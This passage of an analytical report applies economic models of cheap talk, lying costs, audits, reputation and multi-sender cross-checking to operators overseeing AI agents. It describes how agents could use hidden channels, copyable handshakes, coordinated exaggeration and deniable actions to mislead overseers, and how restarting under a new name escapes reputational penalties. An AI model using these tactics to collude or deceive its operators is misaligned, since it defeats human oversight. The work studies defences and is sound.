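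If the side information is a fair coin toss that both parties saw, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1 with two states, so the sender can secretly tell the receiver the state. With three states the sum is 1.5, so the receiver can't always learn the state. A special case is Claude Shannon's 1949 result that perfect secrecy with a uniformly random key requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. The side information can also be a fact about the world that is connected to the state, so nobody has to prepare a key. Two agents working on the same task may well know such facts.

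#### What the receiver's actions give away

Even when a message stays secret, the actions it prompts can be visible. Cheng and colleagues cite the American businesswoman Martha Stewart, who sold all her shares in the drug company ImClone shortly before bad news about it became public. The timing made investigators suspect a private tip. Stewart said there had been an earlier agreement to sell if the price fell below $60, which would have explained the sale using only public information. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that agreement was fabricated.

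Deniability limits the receiver only when the evidence is directional, meaning that it becomes steadily more or less likely as the state rises. Evidence that becomes less likely as the state rises can justify the default action or a lower one, but never a higher one. The receiver can learn at most that the state is no higher than some cutoff. If the evidence instead becomes more likely as the state rises, the receiver can learn at most that the state is no lower than some cutoff. When the evidence is mixed, deniability adds no restriction, because for every available action, some receiver with ordinary preferences might have taken it.

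An example with three states shows how much this matters. Cheng and colleagues give these chances of seeing each kind of evidence:

| State | Evidence points down | Mixed evidence | Evidence points up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| High | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The last column adds up to 1.3, so by the condition of Cavounidis and colleagues, a secret remark cannot always reveal the state, though it can still reveal a lot. The next table assumes that the three states are equally likely and shows how often a receiver could name the right one under the best arrangement. The percentages were calculated for this report.

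| What the receiver has | Correct |
|---|---|
| Public evidence only | 53% |
| Evidence and a secret remark, if nobody watches its actions | 90% |
| Evidence and a secret remark, if its actions must be deniable | 67% |

The remark is meaningless to the observer in both of the last two rows, but when the receiver has to act deniably, it gains almost two-thirds less from the remark. An observer who can't decode a message can still check whether the public evidence explains what the receiver did, so a receiver who expects this check has to leave much of the secret unused.

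A cutoff may still be all the receiver needs, for instance to decide whether to sell. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues more generally that limiting how many bits agents can leak does not limit harm, because a single bit can settle a decision.

The receiver's cover also depends on the observer not knowing exactly what the receiver wants. If the observer did know, each piece of evidence would normally justify only one action, and a receiver that had to keep its actions deniable could not use the remark. Investigators can rarely know an investor that well, but the operator of an AI agent may be able to run it again without the remark and see what it does. The tests of receivers' actions discussed later rely on a similar idea.

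Watching for longer may also help, because an observer who sees enough pairs of remarks and evidence can discover a fixed relationship between them. But Cheng and colleagues point out that the sender and receiver could agree in advance to keep changing the relationship, so even a long record may not reveal it.

### What an observer could change

The agents in *Subversive Conversations* design the conversation themselves, and the observer can't shorten it, restrict what they may say, interrupt, or force a vote. That describes a member of the public reading leaked minutes fairly well, but the operator of a system of AI agents has more power. The 2021 version leaves open how an observer would want to use that power, though for the mine one can work out what a limit on length would do.

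In this example, the managers gain 1 from each good or mediocre project they accept and lose 1 from each bad one. They choose their favorite plan among those that give the public no grounds to object. The public scores projects as before, and a decision counts as a turn. The table shows averages over the nine equally likely projects, calculated for this report.

| Turns allowed | Good, mediocre and bad projects accepted | Managers' payoff | Public's payoff |
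|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 4/9 | 0 |
| 2 | 3, 2, 0 | 5/9 | 1/9 |
| 3 or more | 3, 3, 0 | 6/9 | 0 |

With one turn, one manager has to decide alone. The benefit manager would accept any project with a benefit of at least ½, including a bad one. With two turns, one manager reports and the other decides, so they can avoid every bad project but must give up a mediocre one to keep the public from objecting. A third turn lets them accept the mediocre project too.

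A limit of two turns therefore helps the public, but a limit of one loses the gain. An operator would need to know the decision problem quite well to choose the right limit. In the version with continuous benefits and costs, the agents need at least three turns whenever 0 < *c* < 1, and at least four for a single plan that works at every *c*. So short limits also constrain the agents somewhat in that version, as long as they can't continue the conversation elsewhere.

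Extra turns help the managers because they share the same goal. But when every kind of sender wants the same response, cheap talk conveys nothing. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves for one such game that no finite number of extra rounds changes this, so limiting the length of the conversation would achieve nothing there.

Changing who speaks first doesn't help the public in the mine example. The cost manager could start by saying whether the cost is ½, and the rest of the conversation would work the same way with the roles reversed. Making both managers speak at once also doesn't help if they can keep talking, because one can always say something meaningless while the other says something useful.

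Restricting the set of messages is also less effective than it looks. The managers' opening turn uses only two messages, and the second turn needs only one besides the decision itself. A form that allowed just "yes" and "no" would be enough for them, since they can agree on what the words mean. Requiring proof of every statement is not enough either if the managers can choose how much to prove. The 2021 version notes that its results carry over to statements that the observer can verify. If the managers had to prove both exact figures before deciding, the public could pick out every mediocre project. This requirement would remove their choice of what to reveal. Formats that leave the sender nothing to choose, covered later, extend this idea.

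A partial restriction on communication can also make matters worse. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models an AI assistant and a human who each see only part of the situation. The assistant can act on its own or defer to the human, who may switch it off. If the two can talk beforehand but only with a limited set of messages, the assistant can defer less often than if they couldn't talk at all, even though it can tell the human something about what it has seen.

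## Making false messages costly

Limits on how agents talk work well only if the operator knows a good deal about the decision the agents face. An operator can instead let agents say what they like but put those that make false statements at a disadvantage. Economists have studied tests that weaker candidates find harder to pass, and penalties for claims that turn out to be false. A hidden channel can ruin a test, because one agent can send another the answers. Penalties are less vulnerable, because an operator can discover that a claim is false without finding the hidden message.

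### A test that weaker agents find harder

The idea that a cost can make a claim believable goes back to Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In the earlier schooling example, employers paid 2 to workers with one unit of education and 1 to the rest. The lecture slides *Spence's Job Market Signaling Model* let employers require any amount of education, *y*\*, for the higher wage. As before, *y* units cost the weaker workers *y* and the more able ones *y*/2.

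- A weaker worker stays out if 2 − *y*\* ≤ 1, which means that *y*\* must be at least 1.
- An abler worker takes part if 2 − *y*\*/2 ≥ 1, which means that *y*\* can be at most 2.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. At 2, the abler worker keeps only 1, so the education uses up the whole raise.

An operator could use the same idea to assign jobs to AI agents, by requiring a set of sample tasks that take a weaker agent more computing time. Suppose, in an example worked out for this report, an abler agent passes some of the answers to a weaker one through a hidden channel, which cuts the weaker agent's cost from *y* to *cy*. The weaker agent now declines the tasks only if *y*\* ≥ 1/*c*, while the abler agent still does them only if *y*\* ≤ 2.

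| *c* | Requirements that separate | Most the abler agent can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no leak) | 1 to 2 | 1.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 to 2 | 1.38 |
| 0.6 | 1.67 to 2 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | only 2 | 1.00 |
| Below 0.5 | none | – |

The leak hurts honest, more capable agents well before the test stops working, because the operator has to make the test harder to keep weaker agents out. Once *c* falls below ½, the weaker agent passes more easily than the more capable one, and no requirement can separate them.

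The test depends on the difference in cost between the two agents, not on how low their costs are. If a new tool halved the cost for both, requirements between 2 and 4 would separate them, so the operator could double the requirement. This would fail only if the requirement could not be raised far enough.

A leak may also reach only some of the weaker agents. If abler and weaker agents are equally common and a fifth of the weaker ones get the leaked answers, the agents who pass have an average productivity of 1.83 instead of 2. If all the weaker agents get the answers, the average falls to 1.5, the same as for the whole group, and the test is worthless. The abler agents lose from this too, so they need some reason to share, such as a reward paid to the team.

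### Cover letters after ChatGPT

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied a real market in which a signal suddenly became easy to produce. On Freelancer.com, people apply for short jobs by naming a price and writing a short proposal. Tailoring a proposal to the job used to take effort. Then ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the platform added a tool that writes proposals at the click of a button. The study is about people hiring people, and nobody was passing hidden messages, but employers couldn't see who had used the tool.

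The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to mid-2024. A language model scored each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how well it fitted the job. If a proposal nearly copied others by the same worker, the researchers removed its points for fit. They measured effort as the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged only a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

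That minute and a half was informative to employers. A given worker wrote better-fitting proposals when spending more time on them, and hired workers who had spent more time were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved the applicant's chances as much as lowering the bid by $25.67, in a market where most bids were between $30 and $250.

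By the spring of 2024, the same improvement was worth $14.85. Proposals from the platform's tool scored 11.88 on average, compared with 5.16 for proposals before ChatGPT, and those that took longer tended to score lower. Scores also no longer predicted a five-star job. The later sample has only 1,659 hired workers, but the estimated link was almost exactly zero, so the small sample probably isn't the whole explanation. Scores varied more than before, but the differences no longer showed who had made an effort.

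Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to the earlier data and simulated a market without proposals to estimate what a complete loss of the signal would do. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%. Employers gained slightly, because lower wages made up for weaker hires, so the able workers bore most of the loss. The real market did not lose the signal completely, since a good proposal kept more than half its value.

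*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) analyzes 5.8 million applications on the same platform around the tool's launch. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so the others served as a comparison group. The tool most helped the workers who had tailored their letters least, which narrowed the gap much as a fall in *c* does. The correlation between tailoring and getting an employer's reply fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell them from letters written with it.

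Employers instead relied more on workers' reputation scores, which summarize past work on the platform. The correlation between employers' replies and these scores rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs, at least in the first months. A signal can therefore fail without much visible harm if its readers have another one, although newcomers without a record may be worse off.

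### A price on exaggeration

In Spence's model, the signal itself is costly. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) instead attaches a cost only to false messages. That cost could come from audits, the effort of faking evidence, or a dislike of lying.

Take the computing job again, where the receiver wants to allot the needed share θ and the sender wants θ + *b*. Now the sender also pays *k*(*m* − θ)² for claiming a need of *m*. Suppose every sender overstates by the same amount *d* and the receiver subtracts it. If a sender claims slightly more than that, by a tiny amount ε, its allotment rises by ε and its loss from the allotment falls by about 2*b*ε. Its lying cost rises by about 2*kd*ε. The two balance when

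*d* = *b*/*k*

So senders exaggerate more when their bias is larger and less when the penalty for lying is larger. The receiver corrects for the exaggeration, but senders keep exaggerating because one who told the truth would get *d* too little.

The rule does not hold exactly at either end of the scale. A sender whose job needs nothing tells the truth because there is no lower claim to distance itself from, and exaggeration grows from there toward *b*/*k*. At the top, no sender can claim more than the whole budget, so those with the greatest needs all make that claim and the receiver can't tell them apart. Kartik proves that some pooling of this kind remains however large the penalty for lying, as long as senders with greater needs never make lower claims. The next table, calculated for this report, applies his formulas to a bias of 0.12.

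| Cost of lying, *k* | Needs the receiver learns exactly | Largest exaggeration among them | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cheap talk) | none | – | 0.0352 |
| 0.25 | below 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.0070 |
| 0.5 | below 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.0020 |
| 1 | below 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.0004 |

Even a modest lying cost removes most of the receiver's loss. It also lowers the sender's average loss, which at *k* = 1 is 0.027 including the lying cost, compared with 0.0496 under cheap talk.

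At *k* = 1, most senders also claim almost exactly their need plus their bias. The language models tested by Hasani Balyani and colleagues did the same, so their messages were much like those of a sender that loses as much from a false number as from an equally wrong allotment. The match is suggestive at best, because that benchmark had no penalty for lying.

Lying costs can make messages informative even where cheap talk conveys nothing. In the class of equilibria that Kartik favors, messages are uninformative only if *b* ≥ *k* + ¼. At *b* = 0.3 and *k* = 0.25, the receiver learns every need below 0.20 exactly, and its loss falls from 0.083 to 0.043 (calculated here).

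A laboratory experiment by De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) gives the model some support. Senders could send free messages, burn money, or do both. They preferred free messages, and those in high states began to burn money only when the conflict of interest grew. Kartik's lying costs fitted the results better than the other explanations the researchers considered.

### Checks that catch only some lies

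Kartik's model assumes a penalty for lying. A receiver who sometimes catches lies can create a penalty by changing what it does afterward. Balbuzanov (2019) and Dziuda and Salas (2018) added lie detection to Crawford and Sobel's model, and Sadakane and Tam (2022) summarize their results in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*. When a claim is false, the receiver has a fixed chance of finding out, but the check doesn't reveal the truth.

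Balbuzanov found that full revelation can be an equilibrium if the bias is small and the chance of detection is neither too low nor too high. An upper limit seems strange at first. One arrangement for the computing job shows where it can come from (worked out here). If the receiver catches a false claim below ½, it assumes that the job needs the whole budget. If it catches a false claim of ½ or more, it assumes that the job needs nothing. With a detection probability *p*, every sender then does best by telling the truth if

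*p*(1 − *p*) ≥ 4*b*²

At *b* = 0.12, this holds for any *p* between about 6% and 94%. Below that range, a sender gains from small exaggerations despite the risk of being caught. Above it, a sender that wants nearly the whole budget can claim a need just under ½ and count on being caught. The arrangement works for biases up to ¼ but relies on a receiver that jumps to extreme conclusions after a lie. An operator could program an agent to do this, but few receivers would do it otherwise.

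Dziuda and Salas studied a sender that always wants the highest possible action. Such a sender shares no interest with the receiver, and full revelation is impossible. With plausible restrictions on the receiver's beliefs, low senders lie by imitating high ones, and all others tell the truth. Middling senders stay honest because a receiver who caught them lying would assume they were low. The next table shows this report's calculations for a sender that wants the largest possible allotment.

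| Chance of catching a lie | Senders who lie | Honest and fully believed | Honest but discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | needs below 0.49 | 0.49 to 0.51 | above 0.51 |
| 50% | needs below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 | above 0.60 |
| 90% | needs below 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.85 | above 0.85 |

Suppose, for example, that the check has a 50% chance of catching a lie, and a liar claims to need more than 0.60. The receiver allots 0.60 if the check misses the lie and 0.20 if it catches it. The average is 0.40, so a sender whose job needs exactly 0.40 gains nothing by lying. Lying hurts the senders with the greatest needs, because the receiver can't tell them apart from undetected liars and allots only 0.60 to both.

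Better detection doesn't always reduce lying. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) considers a sender that can commit in advance to how often it will lie and whose only loss when caught is that the receiver doesn't believe it. In an example calculated here from their model, 30% of a seller's products are good, and a buyer buys whenever a product is at least 50% likely to be good. Without detection, the seller does best by praising every good product and 43% of the bad ones. If the buyer catches half of all lies, the seller praises 86% of the bad ones. Either way, the buyer buys 60% of the products, and half of those are bad. Detection starts to help this buyer only when it catches more than 57% of lies. An operator that catches agents lying more often after improving its checks therefore can't assume the checks work, and it has to penalize the agents it catches.

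### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a lie earns the sender *g* if nobody catches it. With probability *p*, a check catches the lie, and the sender gets nothing and pays a penalty *F*. An honest message earns 0. Lying then earns (1 − *p*)*g* − *pF* on average, so the sender stays honest if

*pF* ≥ (1 − *p*)*g*

If a sender gains *g* = 10 from an uncaught lie and checks catch lies with probability *p* = 0.1, lying gains the sender 9 on average before penalties. The penalty *F* for a caught lie must then be at least 90 to deter lying. This minimum falls to 10 if *p* = 0.5 and rises to 990 if *p* = 0.01. A heavy penalty can make up for rare checks, provided the checks never accuse an honest sender.

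They sometimes will. If a check wrongly flags 2% of honest messages, a penalty of 90 costs an honest sender 1.8 per message on average. Honesty has now become less attractive, so the penalty has to rise further. With a false-alarm rate *f*, the condition is

(*p* − *f*)*F* ≥ (1 − *p*)*g*

In the example, *F* must be at least 112.5, and an honest sender loses 2.25 per message. No penalty works when *f* equals *p*, which is the case for an observer who tries to punish undetectable hidden messages by reading them.

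Most penalties may also fall on honest senders. If only 1% of messages are lies, about 95% of the messages the check flags at these rates are true (calculated here). This is unfair, and it can make honest senders more likely to lie. *The effects of feedback on lying behavior* reports an experiment with people in which the prospect of feedback reduced lying, but honest people whom the imperfect detector wrongly punished became three times as likely to lie as those it correctly rewarded.

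#### Checking the claim instead of the channel

Because none of these conditions involves a hidden message, the operator only has to compare the open claim with the facts, for example by finding out later which supplier had the parts.

In the earlier example, the sender had a valuable partner and a minor competitor. Once it could reach its partner in secret, it gained 1 by misleading the competitor openly, so the open message became worthless. If the operator checks one claim in ten, with no false alarms, a penalty of 9 removes that gain. The sender can keep writing to its partner in secret, and the operator doesn't need to know about it. The competitor can believe the open message again and finds the parts every time instead of half the time.

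With a dangerous competitor, the sender gains 3 by lying, so the penalty has to be 27. It then gives the competitor information that it would not have had even without a hidden channel. (These figures are also calculated here.)

A penalty for false claims does not deter silence. The sender with the minor competitor gets 2 by telling the truth openly but 2.5 by saying nothing and letting the competitor guess. Kartik shows that silence need not be a problem when everyone knows which way the sender wants to exaggerate, because the receiver can assume that a silent sender has the lowest need. With two suppliers there is no lowest state to assume, so the operator has to require an answer or penalize silence by at least 0.5. False alarms make this more important, because an honest sender who risks a fine on every message also has a reason to stay silent.

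The penalty also can't be applied to statements that are true but leave out what matters, like those of the two managers with the mine. For claims that nobody can check, an operator can instead base payments on other agents' reports. To penalize the hidden channel itself, the operator needs a test with a known chance of detecting it. Comparing how different listeners react can provide such a test.

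### Reputation, and agents that can start again

A bad reputation can penalize lying without anyone having to collect a fine. If receivers stop believing a sender once they catch it lying, the sender loses whatever it would have gained from their trust. If trust is worth 5 per round, the sender must expect at least 18 more rounds for this loss to match a penalty of 90 (calculated here).

An AI agent may not have that many rounds left. If its operator shuts it down at the end of the task, lying in the last round carries no reputational penalty. If it can restart under a new name, it loses at most what the name costs plus the earnings it gives up as a newcomer. Making newcomers work for 18 rounds before anyone trusts them would restore the penalty of 90, but each honest newcomer would lose 90 too.

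Operators could instead attach the reputation to something that lasts, such as the underlying model or the company that runs it. If one copy lied, all the copies would then be trusted less. This would give the company a strong reason to train and supervise its agents well. It would deter the copy itself only if that copy's goals or training made it care whether the others are trusted.

False alarms matter more when many copies share one record. With a false alarm rate of 2%, 100 honest messages have an 87% chance of setting off at least one alarm, so receivers can't drop a model after its first alarm, but they can judge it by its alarm rate. Over 1,000 checked messages, a model that always told the truth would set off about 20 alarms, and one that always lied would set off about 100 if the check caught a tenth of its lies (calculated here). A model that lies only when the stakes are high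 would be much harder to detect.

Receivers also have to act on what they know about a sender. In the Stag Hunt experiments by El Mir and colleagues, many agents kept cooperating with a constant liar. A liar has little to lose from a bad reputation among such partners.

Wanting a good reputation can even lead a sender to lie. Min and Ederer point to a cheap-talk model by Stephen Morris (2001), in which a sender that shares the receiver's preferences may lie to seem unbiased, so that the receiver will believe it later. Similarly, an AI agent that wants to seem free of hidden loyalty to a partner might avoid recommending that partner even when the partner is the best choice.

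### Committing to audits, or to none

A penalty deters lying only if agents expect somebody to check. In Sadakane and Tam's model, the receiver hears a claim and then decides whether to pay to check it. If every sender told the truth, checking would waste money, so the receiver would stop and senders would lie again. Unless the receiver can commit to checking, then, inspection helps only if some lying remains. In the equilibrium that is best for the receiver in their main example, low senders imitate high ones, the receiver checks high claims at random, and middling senders make a vague claim that nobody checks.

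The information the receiver gets from these checks is worth only as much as the resources they use, and the receiver gains only because the checks deter senders from lying. An operator of AI agents can do better than this receiver by programming random checks at a fixed rate, as long as nobody switches them off when they stop finding lies.

Committing to the opposite is sometimes better. *Do Actions Speak Louder than Words?* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2014) considers two decision-makers who act one after the other and who each care about both actions. The first knows the state θ, takes an action and sends a costless message. The second either relies on the message or audits the first one's action, also at no cost, and then acts. There are no fines, so the audit only reveals θ.

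Suppose first that the first decision-maker wants both actions to be higher by *b* than the second does, as with two political parties that disagree about emissions. If nobody audits, the first decision-maker chooses θ + *b*. If it expects an audit, its action also becomes a signal, so it chooses θ + 2*b* in the hope of raising the second action. The second decision-maker then works out θ correctly, but the first action is 2*b* too high, which gives it a loss of 4*b*². If it relies on the message instead, its loss is *b*² plus the loss from any uncertainty the message leaves. When *b* is large enough, the second decision-maker does better by promising never to audit.

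With another kind of conflict, the audit works perfectly. Suppose each decision-maker wants only its own action to be higher, as when two successive managers each want perks for themselves but not for the other. The first is tempted to choose θ + *b*, but a high action would encourage its successor to take more, which the first doesn't want. With the payoffs in this model, the two effects cancel out, and the first decision-maker chooses exactly θ.

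A hidden channel can change whether auditing is the better policy. In the first kind of conflict, with the computing job's uniform states and *b* = 0.12, the second decision-maker loses 0.050 if it relies on the most informative open message and 0.054 if it audits, so it should commit not to audit. If the first decision-maker can secretly tell an insider everything, and the open message becomes uninformative as a result, the loss from relying on that message rises to 0.098, and auditing is much better. (These figures are calculated here and account for the fact that a need can't fall below zero.) An operator who decided not to audit because the agents' reports were good enough should therefore reconsider if they suspect a hidden channel.

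Anderlini and colleagues assume that the audit reveals an action the first decision-maker chose knowing that somebody would see it. Their argument against auditing is weaker when the operator can check a claim against the facts and fine the sender if it is false, because this doesn't create the same temptation to distort the action.

### A handshake that anyone can copy

The cost of signaling also matters to insiders, who need some way to recognize one another. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), Robson imagined a population stuck in a poor equilibrium, in which a few mutants appear that carry a costless signal. They play the old way against everyone without the signal, so they lose nothing, and they reach a better equilibrium among themselves. Robson called this signal a secret handshake.

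Whether a signal stays informative depends on what others gain by copying it. In the Stag Hunt, a hare hunter gains nothing by posing as a stag-hunting partner. In price-fixing, a seller can gain by posing as a partner, because it profits most by undercutting rivals that keep their prices high.

Suppose two cooperating sellers get 3 each and two competing sellers get 1 each. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. When 20% of sellers use the handshake to cooperate only with each other and the rest always compete, handshakers average 1.4 and the others 1. A seller that copies the handshake but competes averages 1.8, so copying spreads. Once these impostors outnumber genuine handshakers by more than two to one, handshakers do worse than sellers who ignore the signal, and the signal is no longer informative even to handshakers (calculated here).

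An operator who learns colluding agents' signal could have its own test agents send it and then compete. The colluding agents could respond by replacing a signal that anyone can copy with one that requires a secret key. The key would prove that its holder belongs to the group, but it wouldn't stop a member from undercutting the others.

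## Comparing the reports of agents who can collude

A penalty for lying works only if someone eventually learns the truth. An operator who can't find out how much a job needed can still ask several agents who know and compare their answers. If at least three agents know the truth and all but one give the same report, the operator can rely on that report, so a single liar doesn't affect the operator's conclusion. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) proves that honest reporting is then an equilibrium. *Mediated Cheap Talk Design (with proofs)* (2022) relies on the same majority rule, but leaves open what happens when some of the agents coordinate their lies, which a hidden channel between them would let them do.

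### Two reports of one number

Suppose two agents have inspected the earlier computing job, which needs a share θ of a budget, and each wants the receiver to allot 0.12 more than the job needs. One agent alone could convey only whether θ is below or above 0.26. With two, the receiver can learn θ exactly by allotting the smaller of their reports. If one agent tells the truth, the other loses by understating and gains nothing by exaggerating, because the receiver ignores the higher report. *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk* (Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger, 2019) traces this rule to Krishna and Morgan.

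Now suppose the agents secretly agree that both will add 0.12. The receiver then allots exactly what they want. Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, points out that neither agent has a reason to break such an agreement. A lower report would reduce the allotment, and a higher one would not increase it. The agents therefore don't need to trust each other as long as they agree on the same lie.

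The rule also fails if one agent wants more than the job needs and the other wants less, because the second would understate the need. Battaglini shows that the receiver can still learn the true state if the two biases add up to no more than half the range of possible states. But the receiver must draw extreme conclusions from some disagreements, and honest reporting stops being an equilibrium if each agent has even a tiny chance of misreading the state.

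### Asking each agent a different question

Battaglini's main result, published in 2002, is that these difficulties largely disappear when the state has two dimensions. Suppose a job needs *x* units of processor time and *y* units of memory, and that any values are possible. One agent, the processor agent, wants an extra unit of processor time, so its bias is (1, 0). The memory agent wants an extra unit of memory, so its bias is (0, 1). An agent's loss is the squared distance between the allotment and its target. The method works like this:

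1. The receiver asks the processor agent how much memory the job needs, and the memory agent how much processor time it needs.
2. It allots the amounts they report.
3. If the memory agent is honest, the processor agent gets *x* units of processor time whatever it says. That is one unit too few for its taste, which costs it a loss of 1, but it can't do anything about it.
4. Its own report affects only the memory, where it wants what the receiver wants. It therefore tells the truth, and the memory agent does so for the same reason.

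The receiver learns both numbers, and it would learn them just as well if each agent wanted a thousand extra units.

The biases don't have to be at right angles. Suppose the second agent wants an extra unit of both resources, a bias of (1, 1). The receiver can ask the processor agent for the total, *x* + *y*, and the second agent for *x*. If the second agent overstates *x* by *d*, the receiver allots *d* too much processor time and *d* too little memory. The second agent's loss is then (*d* − 1)² + (*d* + 1)² = 2 + 2*d*², which is smallest when *d* is zero (calculated here). In general, each agent reports how far the state lies in the direction of the other's bias. Its report can then move the allotment only at right angles to its own bias, and any such move takes the allotment further from the agent's target.

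The construction fails only when the two biases lie on one line, in the same or opposite directions, because the receiver then has no second question to ask.

Experiments with people give the idea moderate support. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested a small version with two possible values on each dimension and confirmed that receivers learn more from two senders than from one. Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, found that receivers learned the whole truth in particular settings but usually learned only part of it, and that senders tended to exaggerate.

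### Answers that cannot both be true

Battaglini's method assumes that every pair of answers describes a possible state. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) gives an example where some pairs don't. A policymaker divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education than the facts justify, and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. The method has the left-wing analyst report the military's needs and the right-wing analyst report education's. If the first says 30% and the second says 80%, the answers add up to more than the budget, and the method doesn't specify how the policymaker should respond. The analysts may not be honest unless the policymaker has a response that deters both of them from causing such a conflict.

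Ambrus and Takahashi find that full revelation is still possible if the biases are small compared with the range of states. For example, if the possible states fill a disc of radius 1 and the biases point in different directions, neither bias may be longer than 1. If the range is bounded and the biases are very large, the receiver needs an outcome that both senders like least, which it can threaten to choose whenever their reports disagree. In the budget example, that outcome is spending everything on healthcare.

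Such a threat is drastic when the disagreement could be an honest mistake. When the possible states form a two-dimensional region with a smooth edge, Ambrus and Takahashi prove that small punishments for small discrepancies can't support full revelation, however small the biases, unless the biases point the same way. But for regions with corners, such as budgets, Meyer and colleagues find that mild punishments are enough whenever full revelation is possible at all, in a model that allows arbitrarily large biases. They propose a "min rule", which picks the mildest response that still deters both senders. For the budget, the policymaker could ask both analysts for the education and military figures, give each area the smaller figure reported for it, and leave the rest to healthcare (worked out here).

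Meyer and colleagues also consider a receiver who doesn't know the direction of each sender's bias. When the senders disagree, the receiver must respond in a way that would deter misreporting whatever their biases are, and full revelation is possible only if it would be possible for each pair of bias directions separately. An operator who isn't sure what its agents want has the same problem.

### Trading favors

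In all these results, each sender decides alone whether to lie. If the processor agent and the memory agent agreed on their reports first, each could exaggerate the resource that the other wants. If the processor agent adds half a unit to the memory figure and the memory agent adds half a unit to the processor figure, the allotment shifts by (0.5, 0.5). Each agent's loss falls from 1 to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and the receiver's loss rises from 0 to 0.5. The next table, calculated for this report, gives the processor agent's loss first and the memory agent's second.

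| | Memory agent honest | Memory agent exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Processor agent honest | 1, 1 | 0.25, 1.25 |
| Processor agent exaggerates | 1.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Both agents do better if both exaggerate, but each can then cut its own loss from 0.5 to 0.25 by breaking the agreement, so they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Battaglini proves that with squared losses, no agreement of this kind holds if the agents can only talk. To defeat the method, they therefore need a way to enforce their agreement as well as a hidden channel.

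Repetition can give agents a reason to keep an agreement to exaggerate. Suppose each agent sees the allotments and would stop exaggerating for good after a betrayal. Keeping the agreement is then worthwhile if the chance of another such job is at least one in three (calculated here).

It can also help agents collude if one can prove what it has already reported, because the second can then respond to a report that the first can no longer change. Battaglini found that when senders report in turn, the method is safe if their biases are at right angles but can fail otherwise. For the agents with biases (1, 0) and (1, 1), if the first proves that it has overstated the total by one unit, the second does best by overstating the processor time by half a unit. The first agent's loss then falls from 1 to 0.5 and the second's from 2 to 0.5, without either having to promise anything (calculated here).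 An operator who uses this method should therefore keep each report sealed until all the agents have answered.

### When no arrangement works

Zapechelnyuk (2013), in *Eliciting information from a committee*, worked out when better questions can protect the receiver even against agents with a binding agreement. Under fairly general conditions, a receiver can get full disclosure from informed experts who collude if and only if the resulting outcome is Pareto undominated for them, meaning no other outcome would be better for some of them and worse for none.

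A direct argument also shows that if the processor and memory agents can enforce an agreement, no arrangement can always reveal the state, whatever questions the receiver asks. Suppose some arrangement did. When a job needs (*x*, *y*), the agents could send the reports they would have sent for a job that needs (*x* + 0.5, *y* + 0.5). The receiver would believe them and allot half a unit too much of each resource, which both agents prefer.

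Now suppose the biases are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so that one agent wants more processor time than the job needs and the other wants less. Any shift in processor time that pleases one displeases the other, and a shift in memory displeases both, so the agents have no false report to agree on. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that full revelation is always possible in equilibrium when the range of states is unlimited. The receiver can therefore learn everything here, and the agents' ability to collude doesn't change that.

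Battaglini's method needs biases that point in different but not opposite directions. Such biases always leave some direction that both agents like, so wherever the method works, a binding agreement between them could defeat it. The method doesn't work for directly opposed biases, because they lie on one line. The receiver then has to rely on punishing disagreement, which doesn't tolerate mistakes well.

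Opposition between the agents' biases is useful even when it isn't exact. For two biases of length 1, the next table, calculated for this report, shows what happens if the agents enforce the shift that is best for both and the receiver still believes them. Without collusion, each agent's loss would be 1 and the receiver's would be 0.

| Angle between the biases | Each agent's loss | Receiver's loss |
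|---|---|---|
| 0° (same direction) | 0 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 120° | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 150° | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 180° (opposite) | 1 | 0 |

At 150°, the agents gain so little from colluding that a small penalty or a little distrust could stop them. A receiver who expects collusion would discount the reports, so it would lose information rather than be fooled.

Opposing biases prevent collusion less reliably when the agents can pay each other. If one agent wants 1 unit more than the job needs and the other wants 0.4 less, they can't agree on a lie without payments. But shifting the outcome up by 0.3 reduces their combined loss from 1.16 to 0.98, so the first agent can afford to compensate the second (calculated here). Agents that can pay each other act like a single sender with the average of their biases. The algebra is the same as Goltsman and Pavlov's for one sender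 with two audiences. The average is zero only if the biases are opposite and equal in size.

### What a second opinion can check

*Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021) considers two experts with identical preferences, the worst case for collusion. Each expert chooses what to investigate, and the decision-maker sees their choices but not the results. Each then reports privately. The experts do best by running the same study. Their results then always match, so if their reports differ, the decision-maker knows that at least one of them lied.

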